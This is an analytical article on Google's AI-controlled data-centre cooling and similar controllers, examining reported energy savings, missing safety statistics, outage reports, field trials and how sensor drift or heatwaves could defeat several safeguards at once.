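### Why 30% may not be worse than 40%

The 2018 figure looks like a step back from the 40% that Google reported for the recommendation system in 2016. The narrower operating range could explain a smaller saving, but the two figures come from very different comparisons:

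| | Recommendation mode, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | 40% of the energy used for cooling | About 30% of the power used per ton of cooling |
| Compared with | The same site with the recommendations turned off | Performance before AI control |
| Sites | One | Several, with no number given |
| Period | A short test of unstated length | About nine months |

Energy per ton of cooling can fall while total energy falls much less, or even rises. If a plant uses 30% less energy per ton but removes 20% more heat, its total cooling energy falls by only 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84).

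The baseline for 2018 is also ambiguous. "Before AI control" could mean before the AI gave any advice, or it could include the period when operators were applying its recommendations. If the recommendations had already saved 40% at a site, a further 30% would bring the total saving to 58%, but if the baseline came from before the recommendations, the total would be 30%. It is unclear whether any site contributed to both figures, since Evans and Gao described a test at one site and the 2018 figure is an average over several.

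### How much of a data centre's energy this is

In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, Jonathan Koomey, an expert on data-centre energy use, calls machine learning an important development but says cooling accounts for only around 10% of a data centre's energy, so a 30% saving on cooling would cut total energy use by about 3%. He thinks the possible gains from managing the computing itself are ten times as large.

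Cooling probably took less than 10% of the energy at Google's sites. At a PUE of 1.12, overhead is 12 units out of 112, or just under 11% of a site's energy, and cooling is only part of that. In the earlier illustration based on the 2016 results, cooling took 4.5 units, or 4%. Cutting cooling energy by 30% would then reduce the site's total energy use by about 1.2%. Even so, Kava told MIT Technology Review that the project could save millions of dollars.

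The small share also makes it hard for outsiders to check the saving. In the same illustration, the PUE would fall from 1.12 to about 1.107. The average for all of Google's data centres was still around 1.12 when Electronics Cooling discussed it in August 2018. *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (Hölzle, 2020) gives 1.10 for 2019, then a record low. The drop roughly matches the illustration, but new buildings and better equipment also lower the average, and Google has never said what share of its sites the AI controlled.

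### The missing safety figures

Gamble and Gao write that the system was "operating safely and dependably", but they give figures only for the energy saving. Those figures are very weak evidence of safety, because a plant could overheat for 20 minutes once in nine months and still average a 30% improvement. A controller can also save more energy by running closer to its limits, since warmer water usually takes less energy to produce.

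A clean record over those nine months would also have been fairly weak evidence of safety. Suppose the AI controlled five plants and none had a serious incident. The record would cover 45 plant-months and about 390,000 decisions, but if incidents happen at random, it could only show with 95% confidence that they are rarer than about one every 15 plant-months. Five plants could average one incident between them every three months or so and still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting through the nine months without any.

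Better evidence would come from counting how often each safeguard acted and what happened next. Google appears to have published none of the following figures for its own system:

| Figure | What it would help to show | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions removed for uncertainty | How cautious the uncertainty gate was | No |
| Settings refused by the local controller | How many bad settings got past the checks in the cloud | No |
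| Automatic failovers, with their causes | How often AI control had to end, and whether the switch worked | No |
| Operator overrides, with their reasons | How often people noticed a problem that the software had missed | No |
| Safety limits broken, with size and duration | Whether the checks kept the plant within its limits | No |
| Near misses | How close the plant came to a limit without breaking it | No |

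Most of these counts would need context. If the uncertainty gate removed 90% of candidate actions, it might have been very cautious, or the networks might have been poorly trained. It would be more useful to know how often the plant broke a limit after actions that barely passed, compared with actions that passed easily.

If the local controller never refused a setting, the checks in the cloud might have caught every bad one first, or the local limits might be too wide to catch any. Engineers could test the local limits by sending the controller deliberately bad settings and counting how many it refused. A low number of operator overrides is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI works well or that operators trust it too much.

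The number of limit violations has to be compared with the number under rule-based control to show whether the AI did better. Ten violations in a year would be an improvement if the old rules had led to 20 at the same plant in similar weather. Size and duration matter too, because a temperature half a degree over its limit for five minutes and one ten degrees over for an hour each count as one violation.

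Counting near misses is useful because serious failures are rare. If the water must stay below 45°F, a plant that usually peaks at 43°F each day has more room for a bad prediction than one that usually peaks at 44.9°F. Google would have had to define a near miss before counting any, for example as a peak within half a degree of the limit. The sensors already record the data needed for the count.

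Planned tests could add to these records. Peter Pellerzi, the engineer who appeared on Google's podcast in 2025, says staff run emergency tests at the company's data centres either by simulating a failure or by actually switching equipment off to see how everything else responds.

Pellerzi gives an example of why real tests are worth the trouble. Staff had calculated how often a site on backup generators would need a truckload of fuel, but had not allowed for unloading time. When they tried it, they found that a truck could pump out at most 300 gallons a minute, so unloading its 7,200 gallons took at least 24 minutes, plus the time to get through the gate and connect the hoses.

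A test that cuts the link between the cloud and a cooling plant could reveal similar surprises in the failover from AI control. Pellerzi doesn't say whether Google runs such a test. Google's engineers may have all of these results, and Google has commercial reasons not to publish them, but without them outsiders can't verify the safety record. Electronics Cooling remarked as early as 2018 that much of the data from Google's work with AI cooling was unpublished.

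### What Google has said since 2018

Google continued to promote the system after announcing it. Its *Environmental Report 2019* includes a feature titled "Automated AI takes Google data center efficiency to next level". In February 2020, Urs Hölzle, then Google's senior vice president for technical infrastructure, wrote that AI was directly controlling data-centre cooling and saving around 30% on average.

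That is the same figure as in 2018, in almost the same words, although Gamble and Gao had expected further improvements. The saving may have levelled off, or Hölzle may have repeated the old number. Hölzle also calls the software a "recommendation system" but describes it as directly in control. He dates Google's automatic optimisation of cooling to 2014, when Gao's model could only make predictions for people to act on. The post is therefore good evidence that direct control was still in use in early 2020, but it is not a reliable account of how the system had changed.

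The 30% figure appeared again three years later, when the trade magazine Energy Digital (2023) reported that AI had cut the energy Google used for cooling by that amount. The article, based partly on an interview with a Google employee, applied the figure to total cooling energy instead of energy per ton and omitted the baseline.

Pellerzi gave the most informative later account in early 2025, describing the system's behaviour in the present tense. This suggests that it was still running in at least some places more than seven years after the launch. However, Pellerzi works on the construction side and warned listeners about not being an expert in AI.

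Pellerzi also says that the system uses weather forecasts, so it can adjust the plant for conditions expected two hours later. People watching it see the chiller's output fall and wonder what the AI is doing. Then the fans and pumps speed up slightly, and the plant provides the same cooling with less power. The 2018 announcement doesn't mention forecasts. Google may have added them later, or Gamble and Gao may have left them out.

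The safeguards also have to allow for wrong weather forecasts. Suppose the AI turns down a chiller because cooler air is forecast in two hours, but the cooler air arrives three hours late. If every network in the ensemble receives the same forecast, comparing their predictions may not reveal the error. Making new decisions frequently would help, because the AI could correct its settings as new readings and forecasts came in, provided the chiller could return to full output in time.

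Pellerzi says that computer chips use several times as much power as they did ten years earlier, and that Google has spent about seven years developing ways to cool them with liquid. If the heat doubles while the amount of air and water stays the same, temperatures rise about twice as fast when cooling fails, and a failover has about half as long to work. The experience of 2018 may therefore be a poor guide to the safety margin in a newer building, even if the control software is the same.

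Two of Google's more recent public pages don't mention AI control of cooling. *Driving sustainable innovation for society* describes work on efficient infrastructure, chips and AI models. In the published highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), Google credits hardware, software, clean-energy purchases and other measures with avoiding more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025.

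Google may still be using the system. After eight years, AI-controlled cooling may be too ordinary to advertise. But there seems to be no public confirmation that it was still running in late 2026. Google said in 2018 that the AI controlled "multiple" data centres and has not since given a number. It also hasn't announced whether it widened the AI's operating range as planned.

### Cooling failures at Google's data centres

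Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other businesses, publishes reports on its major outages. Several describe cooling failures that happened after the AI took direct control, and these reports are the closest thing to a public record of what has gone wrong.

The best-known cooling failure happened in London on 19 July 2022, during extreme heat. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), several redundant cooling systems in one data centre failed at the same time, and the building could not stay at a safe temperature. Engineers received an alert about two of the cooling systems at 14:33 local time. They stopped some of customers' lower-priority computing to reduce the heat, but at 18:05 they had to switch off the building's servers to prevent damage and a longer outage. They repaired the cooling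 about four hours later, and most services were back the next day.

During the response, engineers meant to direct internal traffic away from the affected zone, one of three in the London region, but accidentally directed it away from all three. As a result, some customers could not read stored data until the engineers corrected the mistake about six hours later.

The report's summary, root-cause and remediation sections don't explain why the cooling systems failed together or mention AI control, so it's unclear whether an AI was controlling them at the time. (The "followup AIs" they refer to seem to be action items.) Google promised a detailed analysis of the failure and an audit of cooling equipment across its cloud data centres, which would make sense after either a mechanical fault or a control fault. The outage therefore isn't evidence that AI control failed or that it worked.

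The reports on two later cases attribute the cooling failure to an electrical fault. Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024) describes an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, in power equipment at a Frankfurt data centre in October 2024. The arc flash cut part of the building's power and weakened the cooling, and engineers shut down some servers as the temperature rose. The report doesn't mention AI control.

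The other failure happened in July 2026 at a data centre in the Netherlands that another company runs. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a three-millisecond voltage drop knocked a chiller's controller offline. The controller then failed to signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had put the backup cooling out of service, and the server hall reached 44°C (111°F) about two hours after the fault.

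Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control, and later gave the chiller controllers their own portable battery supply. This report doesn't mention AI either, but the failure is relevant to Google's safeguards because a plant that leaves AI control depends on its ordinary local controllers, and a very brief electrical fault can stop one of them from working.

Google Cloud's London region had another major outage in October 2026, which is easy to confuse with the one in 2022 but had an electrical cause unrelated to cooling. *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (Google Cloud, 2026) attributes it to a damaged power cable outside the site and a badly configured controller that failed to start the backup generators. The controller had a standby, but both ran the same logic and relied on the same sensors, so both failed to detect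 that the site had lost power.

Google Cloud writes these reports to explain to customers why a service stopped. If the AI broke a temperature limit and the local controls recovered within ten minutes, customers would notice nothing, and Google would have no reason to publish a report. The reports also cover only cloud services, although the 2018 announcement mentioned Search, Gmail and YouTube. None of the four reports lists AI control as a cause, but because of these gaps they can't show how often it has failed.

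Successes are just as hard to interpret. Google's data centres in Chile kept running during the nationwide blackout in early 2025. Pellerzi credits planning, backup fuel and colleagues around the world who joined a video call to help, but doesn't mention whether the AI or the ordinary rules were running the cooling plants at the time.

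## Live trials of similar controllers

Other teams have published more than Google about how well similar controllers stay within their limits, and the Trane trials most closely match the 2018 system. Live tests are uncommon. Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling and found that most controllers had run only in simulation. The exceptions they list controlled a single office, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses.

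### How the Trane trials compared the two controllers

One site was a university, where the AI ran a chiller plant that cooled several buildings. The other was a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based control alternated daily for three months.

The AI and the rules ran on alternate days. Neighbouring days usually have similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight.

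The team excluded the two hours after each handover, leaving 22 hours a day. They sorted those hours into groups by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. Then they averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups where the plant had spent more time.

A hypothetical example shows why the grouping matters. In mild hours, a plant draws 200 kW under the AI and 250 kW under the rules, a saving of 20%. In hot hours, it draws 475 kW under the AI and 500 kW under the rules, a saving of 5%. If 60% of all hours are mild, the matched saving, weighted by hours, is 14%. But if 70% of the AI's hours happened to be mild and only 50% of the rules' hours were, comparing the two overall averages would give a saving of about 25%.

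### Where the savings shrank

The AI saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Luo and colleagues expect it to save more at an average plant, because Trane's rules had been improved in preparation for the trials.

From 19 July to 1 November 2021, the AI's savings varied with wet-bulb temperature and load. They were largest in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather and at high loads, the AI still beat the rules, but by less. This is probably because the equipment was then running close to full capacity, which left the AI fewer choices. For example, a plant that needs every chiller it has can't save anything by choosing how many to run.

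Those are also the hours when a plant has the least cooling in reserve, so a bad setting could do the most harm at the times when the AI helps least. An operator worried about this could switch to the rules on the hottest days and give up only a small percentage saving, although on a very large load that can still be a lot of electricity.

Luo and colleagues' plot for one site shows the cumulative saving rising over time, much like the line on Google's 2018 graph. They give three possible explanations: the model improved with more data, the team fixed software problems during the trial, or the autumn weather gave the AI more room to save. They could not tell these apart, even with daily switching.

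### How often the plant stayed within its limits

According to the introduction to the 2022 paper, the AI saved energy "while satisfying system constraints", but the detailed result is more modest. A chart for one of the two sites shows how often each controller kept within each observation constraint, averaged over the whole trial. Luo and colleagues say the AI kept within the limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of rule-based control.

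"Most of the time" could describe very different records. The AI was in control for about 45 days of a three-month trial. If it kept within a given limit for 99% of that time, it broke the limit for about 11 hours in total, which could mean 130 separate five-minute lapses or a single 11-hour one. The chart also doesn't show how far a reading went past its limit.

Some of the violations were probably harmless, because a few limits were too tight until the team corrected them. If a correction came partway through the trial, the average mixes performance against the old and new limits.

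The rules took over whenever the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Luo and colleagues mention that these failovers happened but not how often, and they don't explain whether the rest of such a day counted towards the AI, the rules or neither. Leaving those hours out of the AI's record would make it look better, because they came just after it had done badly.

Still, the comparison with the rules is valuable. A controller can save energy by letting the water get too warm more often, but if this one had done so much more often, its rate of violations should have been clearly worse. The rates were similar, so this probably doesn't explain the whole saving. The AI may still have run the plant closer to its limits without crossing them.

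### What the trials could not test

Luo and colleagues added eight adaptations to the core algorithm, including the model tests, the hand-written rules for the number of chillers and the cleaning of sensor data. Measuring each one's contribution would have required eight more versions of the controller, each with one adaptation missing. If all nine controllers shared 90 days, each would run for ten days, which would rarely include enough kinds of weather to compare energy use fairly. Comparing rare violations would take even longer. The team therefore did not test any of the adaptations, or the uncertainty gate, separately.

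The team kept retraining the model and improving the software around it, so the results come from a series of slightly different controllers that engineers were watching closely. These conditions were more protected than years of routine operation would be.

Luo and colleagues describe the test period as a shoulder season, between the hot and cold parts of the year, though the data for one site start in mid-July and include part of the summer. Neither trial lasted a whole year, so the AI may have run on few of the hottest or coldest days, when a plant has to operate in ways that its records hardly cover.

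Differences in the equipment make it harder to apply the results to Google. The Trane controller had more settings and limits, which gave it more ways to go wrong. But two degrees of excess heat would only make a shopping centre uncomfortable, while it might force a data centre to shut down its servers, so a rate of violations that a facility manager accepts could be far too high for Google. Rawat fairly describes the Trane evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment.

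### Google's server-floor experiment

Google's server-floor controller, also described in 2018, had no ensemble. Lazic and colleagues used it to set the fan speeds and water valves of many dozens of air handlers, the units that blow chilled air onto the floor. They aimed to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between aisles near target, using as little fan power and cold water as possible.

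The controller started out knowing almost nothing. Its first model predicted that no reading would ever change, whatever the settings. For about three hours, it then made random adjustments to every fan and valve:

next setting = current setting + random step

The controller had to keep each setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. It also could not change a setting by more than a fixed amount in one step, partly because large jumps can wear out the hardware. If a fan's range were 40% to 80% and its speed were 78%, a random increase of 4 percentage points would take it only to 80%. For a building with no records of past operation, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

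From the results, the software learned a linear model, in which each prediction is a weighted sum:

next readings = weighted recent readings + weighted recent settings + weighted outside conditions

"Recent" means the last five 30-second steps. The outside conditions are things the controller cannot change, such as the servers' power draw and the temperature of the incoming water. Three hours of data were enough because each reading depended only on the nearest air handlers, and the server floor's repeating layout let many places share the same weights.

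To choose settings, the controller looked for the series with the lowest cost:

cost = sum of q × (reading − target)² + sum of r × (setting − minimum setting)²

The weights q and r determine how much a missed target matters compared with running the fans and valves harder. As usual in predictive control, the controller applied only the first settings in the planned series, then planned again 30 seconds later.

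The limits on range and step size still applied. The software could guarantee these because they restrict the controller's own actions, but it had no firm limit on temperature. A reading above target only added to the penalty the controller tried to minimise, so it might leave the temperature slightly high if correcting it would take a lot of fan power. The controller replanned every 30 seconds, which kept errors from lasting long. That is ten times as often as Google's chiller-plant system, though air handlers also respond faster than a chiller plant.

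With only one model, the controller could not identify doubtful predictions. The restricted range partly compensated for the lack of an uncertainty gate by keeping the equipment in conditions where a straight-line approximation was good enough. Google also restricted the range of its 2018 system, and this experiment is some evidence that the restriction mattered as much as the more sophisticated gate.

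Lazic and colleagues tested three versions of the model for about a day each. They report how much of the time both temperature and pressure were near their targets, with the temperature within 0.25°C, and the average cost of control during that time, in arbitrary units:

| Training data | Time near both targets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random adjustments | 86% | 110 |
| One week of ordinary operation | 77% | 118 |
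| Three hours of always choosing the settings that looked best | 88% | 140 |

The week of ordinary records contained 56 times as much data as either of the other datasets, but it produced the worst control of temperature and pressure. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about the effects of other settings. Choosing the apparent best settings from the start gave good control, but at a much higher cost. A few hours of cautious experimenting gave better overall results than either approach.

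The team also compared a day of the new controller with a week of the existing ones. The new controller cost 94% as much to run with the same kind of temperature target, and about 91% as much when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. The existing controllers held the temperature more tightly, and they were cheaper when the server load was low and the incoming water was cool.

These measurements show how well the controller tracked its targets, but not how often it broke a safety limit. Lazic and colleagues call the operation safe but give no count of violations. Tests lasting about a day were also unlikely to include a major equipment failure or a heatwave.

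### More than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two Chinese server rooms that served a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the controller set the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units.

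The team used offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from existing records and never experiments on the real equipment. They had 15 to 20 months of readings for each room. During training, the software gained reward for using less fan power and less cold water, and lost reward for warm air and for settings that differed greatly from those in the records.

The penalty for warm air in the cold aisle was proportional to ln(1 + e<sup>T − 25</sup>), where T is the temperature in °C and 25 is the limit. The expression equals 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. The penalty begins before the air reaches the limit, which teaches the controller to leave some margin. But it works only during training. Unlike the safety filter in the Trane trials, it doesn't stop a bad setting from reaching the equipment once the controller is running.

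To smooth its commands, the controller sent the average of its last five decisions. If its decisions changed from a steady fan speed of 50% to 80%, the first command would be 56%, and the fan would reach 80% only after five decisions at that speed. This limits the damage from a single strange output, but also delays the response to a real emergency.

As another safeguard, the data centre's operator let the AI take over in stages. At first it could control only four units in each room, while the old controllers ran the rest. After that went well, the operator gave it six, and finally all of them. The units under the old controllers could partly make up for a mistake by the AI, so the early hours are weaker evidence that the AI was safe in full control.

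Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21%. These figures compare the air-cooling units' energy use with the servers' and exclude the chillers. In one room, the units' power draw fell from about 25 kW to 20 kW, while the servers drew more than 550 kW. The highest savings, 21% in one room and 20% in the other, came from runs of 24 and 55 hours with every unit under AI control. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have moved some of the work to the chiller plant. The team checked the pump speed and water temperature for signs of this and found little change.

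None of the production tests recorded a violation of the 25°C limit. If violations happen at random, 2,000 hours without one make it unlikely that they occur more often than about once every four weeks. This is useful evidence but far from proof of long-term safety. In a two-week comparison, temperatures under the old controllers didn't exceed 25°C either, so the lack of violations doesn't show that the AI was safer. The team also plotted the range of temperatures under each controller, so readers can see how much margin was left.

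The researchers also built a small test facility with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where a mistake would do little harm. They set a stricter limit of 22°C and compared their controller with six others, including the method of Lazic and colleagues. They ran each controller for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the other methods did poorly at staying within the limit, while the new controller never exceeded it.

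In the same facility, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the penalty for warm air by five and by ten. The controller stayed within the limit every time, and its energy use changed little. This comes close to testing a safeguard on its own, but the original penalty was already enough to prevent violations, so the test couldn't show what would happen with a weaker penalty or none.

### Reports from companies

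According to *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), an AI began directly controlling the airflow at one of Meta's data-centre regions in 2021. Over the following years, it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. If fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, reducing the airflow by about 7% would be enough to save that much fan energy.

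Meta's main safeguard was to train the AI in a physics-based simulator of the building, where it could practise handling extreme weather and other rare events without putting servers at risk. Meta writes that temperatures "never went out of spec" but supports this with a graph of one temperature profile, and it isn't clear whether "never" refers to the whole pilot or only to the period shown. Meta's post doesn't give a number of hours or mention how often staff had to step in.

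Companies that sell AI control have announced live results too. FLUIX AI (2026) reports that its software controlled cooling at TenHats, a 2-megawatt data centre in Tennessee, over several months. The software ran on site, so it didn't need a cloud connection, and it worked within limits the operators had set. PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.27. The company counted no breaches of the service agreement, which sets out the conditions a data centre promises its customers.

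That count covers only "full control periods", and the announcement doesn't give their length. If the AI handed back control when conditions became difficult, the count would leave out whatever happened next. A plant can also break an internal safety limit without breaking a promise to customers. The energy saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, or 17 kW on average, is a modelled figure. If it accounts for the whole drop in PUE, the servers were drawing only about 190 kW, roughly a tenth of the site's capacity. FLUIX AI expects the same improvement in PUE at full load, but in the Trane trials the savings shrank as the load rose.

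Jim Gao, who started Google's work on AI cooling, now runs Phaidra, which makes controllers for liquid-cooled AI chips. These chips can go from idle to maximum power within seconds, far too fast for a controller that decides every five minutes. Phaidra's software watches the power draw and adjusts the cooling before the liquid warms up. Phaidra (2026) reports that, in live tests on clusters run by NVIDIA and CoreWeave, temperature overshoots were 75% to 80% smaller than with a well-tuned conventional controller. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, describes this as a reduction from 5–6°C to about 1°C.

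The size of an overshoot is a good safety measure because it shows how close the system came to trouble even when nothing went wrong. But Phaidra doesn't report the hours of operation or the number of limits broken. It also suggests using the smaller overshoots to run the cooling liquid warmer, which would use some of the new safety margin to save energy. If the limit is 45°C, operators have to keep the liquid at 40°C with overshoots of 5°C, but could let it reach 44°C with overshoots of 1°C. If the AI then failed and the conventional controller took over, the next overshoot could reach 49°C, so the conventional controller would no longer be a safe backup at 44°C.

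### Results that did not come from live control

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Some papers also make simulated results easy to mistake for live ones. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested their AI on a digital twin, a simulation they had matched to a real site's records, but described the case studies as "on a real-world data center cooling system". They reported energy savings of up to 4.09% without breaking any service limits. The twin's estimates of the cooling plant's power were wrong by 1.86% on average, almost half the largest reported saving.

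*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller that runs in shadow mode on 104 units, recording the settings it would choose without applying them. The paper states that the controller has not yet been shown to save energy or improve comfort in a real building.

Ali and colleagues also publish the numerical limits used in the controller's safeguards. The controller may move a valve by at most 10 percentage points at each five-minute decision. It can leave shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, and it returns to shadow mode automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. An operator can also approve the switch to active control. Those rates look lenient, but because they are published, other engineers can object to them before the controller moves any valves.

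### What each trial reports about safety

Google could have published several of these figures without revealing how its software worked, including a chart of how often each controller stayed within each limit, as in the Trane trials, and a graph of temperatures under the AI and the old controller. It also published the equations of its server-floor controller that same year. Lazic and colleagues thank Daniel Fuenffinger, the operator quoted in the 2018 announcement, among others, for making the experiments with that controller possible.

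As the last column of the table shows, none of the trials reports how many times AI control ended early, whether through an automatic failover or human intervention.

| Trial | Time under AI control | Limits broken | Comparison with the usual controller | Early exits from AI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trane trials | About 45 days at each site | Some; rate for each limit charted for one site | Similar rate of violations | Mentioned, but no number |
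| Google's server floor | About one day per test | No count; closeness to targets reported | Similar share of time near targets | No number |
| Server rooms in China | More than 2,000 hours | None above 25°C | None above 25°C in a two-week comparison | No number |
| Meta's pilot region | Since 2021; hours not given | None, over an unclear period | None given for violations | No number |
| TenHats | Several months; hours not given | No breaches of the service agreement under full AI control | None given for breaches | No number |
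| NVIDIA and CoreWeave clusters | Not given | No count | Overshoots 75–80% smaller | No number |
| Google's 2018 system | About nine months at the time of the announcement | No count | Energy only | No number |

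## Faults that could pass several safeguards at once

A second safety check helps most when it catches the faults that the first one misses. If two checks each miss one fault in 100, one in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in 100 does when they miss the same faults.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common-cause failure as several failures with one shared cause, and point out that it can undo the benefit of redundancy. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each check's misses comes from a cause that defeats every check at once:

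chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one check misses a fault. If p is 1/100 and β is 0.1, two checks both miss about one fault in 925. Using three checks, or even eight, reduces that only to about one in 1,000. If the eight checks were fully independent, they would all miss only one fault in 10<sup>16</sup>.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

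Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. Two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance.

About half the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

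Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of using several programs in this way, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of cases on average, and that a NASA study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent. By their figures, groups of three programs that followed the majority still failed about 17 times less often than the average single program, but they would have failed about 640 times less often if the failures had been independent.

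Google's safeguards differ much more than the 27 student-written versions of one program did, so they may share fewer mistakes in their logic. But the students' programs all received correct data, whereas a faulty sensor in a cooling plant can give wrong data to several safeguards that share no software.

Testing can't easily show how independent the safeguards are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. Even for a more modest target, such as showing with 95% confidence that two checks together miss fewer than one fault in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 test faults without a joint miss.

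No published account follows a real fault through all of Google's safeguards, so the four traces below combine documented features with inferences about how those features would respond. Each table runs from the cloud to the operators, and its last column shows which parts are documented and which are inferred.

### A sensor that slowly drifts

Luo and colleagues documented sensor drift at the Trane sites by comparing two sensors. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the one on the shared supply pipe should read about the same. The readings had moved apart, and jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), which describes a climate-control platform for indoor farming, reports that drift was the main cause of poor control across more than 30 facilities, ahead of weaknesses in the control algorithm.

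Suppose the supply-pipe sensor drifts by 0.1°F a week until it reads 2°F too low. The water must stay at or below 45°F, but water at 47°F now reads as 45°F.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty gate | Spread of the networks' predictions | Passes the settings, because every network has learned from the same false readings | Daily retraining documented for Trane; result inferred |
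| Limits in the cloud | Predicted reading of the pipe sensor | Accept a predicted 45°F when the water will be 47°F | Check documented for Trane; result inferred |
| Acceptance tests at the plant | Proposed settings and current readings | Pass, because the drift is slow and every value is plausible | Tests documented in the patent filing; result inferred |
| Monitoring and failover | Probably the same pipe sensor | Do not act | Announced by Google; sensor and result inferred |
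| Operators | Readings from the pipe and the chillers | Can act at any time if they notice that the sensors disagree | Override announced by Google; the clue is inferred |

The controller helps hide this fault by adjusting the plant to keep the sensor's reading near its target, so the reading stays steady while the true temperature rises. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a control loop can mask a biased sensor in this way.

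Protection against single bad readings doesn't solve the problem of sensor drift either. The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues describe has a proven bound on how much any one corrupt reading can affect its forecasts, but a drifting sensor produces thousands of readings that are each slightly wrong. With three sensors on the supply pipe, the controller could use the middle reading and report any sensor that disagreed, unless all three drifted the same way.

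### The chiller set to 47°F

The same doubt about sensors applies to the Trane chiller that the AI set to 47°F. The chiller's own sensor read 47°F while the sensor on the supply pipe read 45°F, the highest temperature allowed there. Luo and colleagues present this as the AI learning to correct for a miscalibrated sensor.

It was the right decision if the pipe sensor was accurate. But the same two readings have other explanations:

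| Error | Chiller sensor | Pipe sensor | True temperature | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | Yes |
| Pipe sensor reads 2°F low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F | No |
| Chiller sensor reads 1°F high and pipe sensor 1°F low | 47°F | 45°F | 46°F | No |

Even with more data from these two sensors, the AI could not have determined which row was true. It relied on the pipe sensor because engineers had defined the limit by that sensor's readings. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they knew the pipe sensor was accurate.

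In the first case, a 45°F cap on the chiller's setpoint would have wasted some energy by making the water colder than necessary. In the second case, it would have kept the water within the limit, because the chiller controls its output with its own sensor. Combining a cap on the setpoint with a limit on the pipe reading therefore protects better than two limits on the pipe reading. The Trane setpoints could go up to 52°F, so their range did not provide this protection.

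Repairing a sensor can also cause a violation. If the chiller sensor was the faulty one and a technician recalibrates it but leaves the setpoint at 47°F, the chiller will produce water that is actually at 47°F, while the networks may still predict 45°F in the pipe. One day adds only about 300 examples to months of older ones, so a single retraining may not correct that prediction. Monitoring would catch the violation because the pipe sensor is accurate. Pausing AI control and lowering the setpoint before the repair would prevent it.

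If the technician instead corrects a pipe sensor that reads low, the reading jumps from 45°F to 47°F although the water temperature hasn't changed. The resulting failover might look like a false alarm, even though the water had been too warm for weeks.

### A heatwave or an unfamiliar load

A record heatwave strains the AI and the cooling plant at the same time. The networks have to predict conditions outside their training data, and the cooling towers can't make the water as cold. A data centre that takes over another site's computing could likewise have to remove more heat than it ever has.

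| Safeguard | Information it uses | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty gate | Spread of the networks' predictions | Removes doubtful actions before they leave the cloud, if the networks disagree enough | Purpose announced by Google; result inferred |
| Limits in the cloud | Predicted temperatures and flows | Reject actions predicted to break a limit; the rules take over if none remain | Documented for Trane |
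| Acceptance tests at the plant | Proposed settings and current readings | Refuse the settings once a reading leaves its allowed range | Documented in the patent filing |
| Monitoring and failover | Measured conditions | Act after the plant breaks a limit | Announced by Google |
| Operators | Weather forecasts and expected load | Can switch to the rules before the heat or the load arrives | Override announced by Google; use of forecasts inferred |

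The first two safeguards depend on the same networks. If the networks make the same wrong prediction, both safeguards can let a bad setting through, and the plant may not react until the water is already warming.

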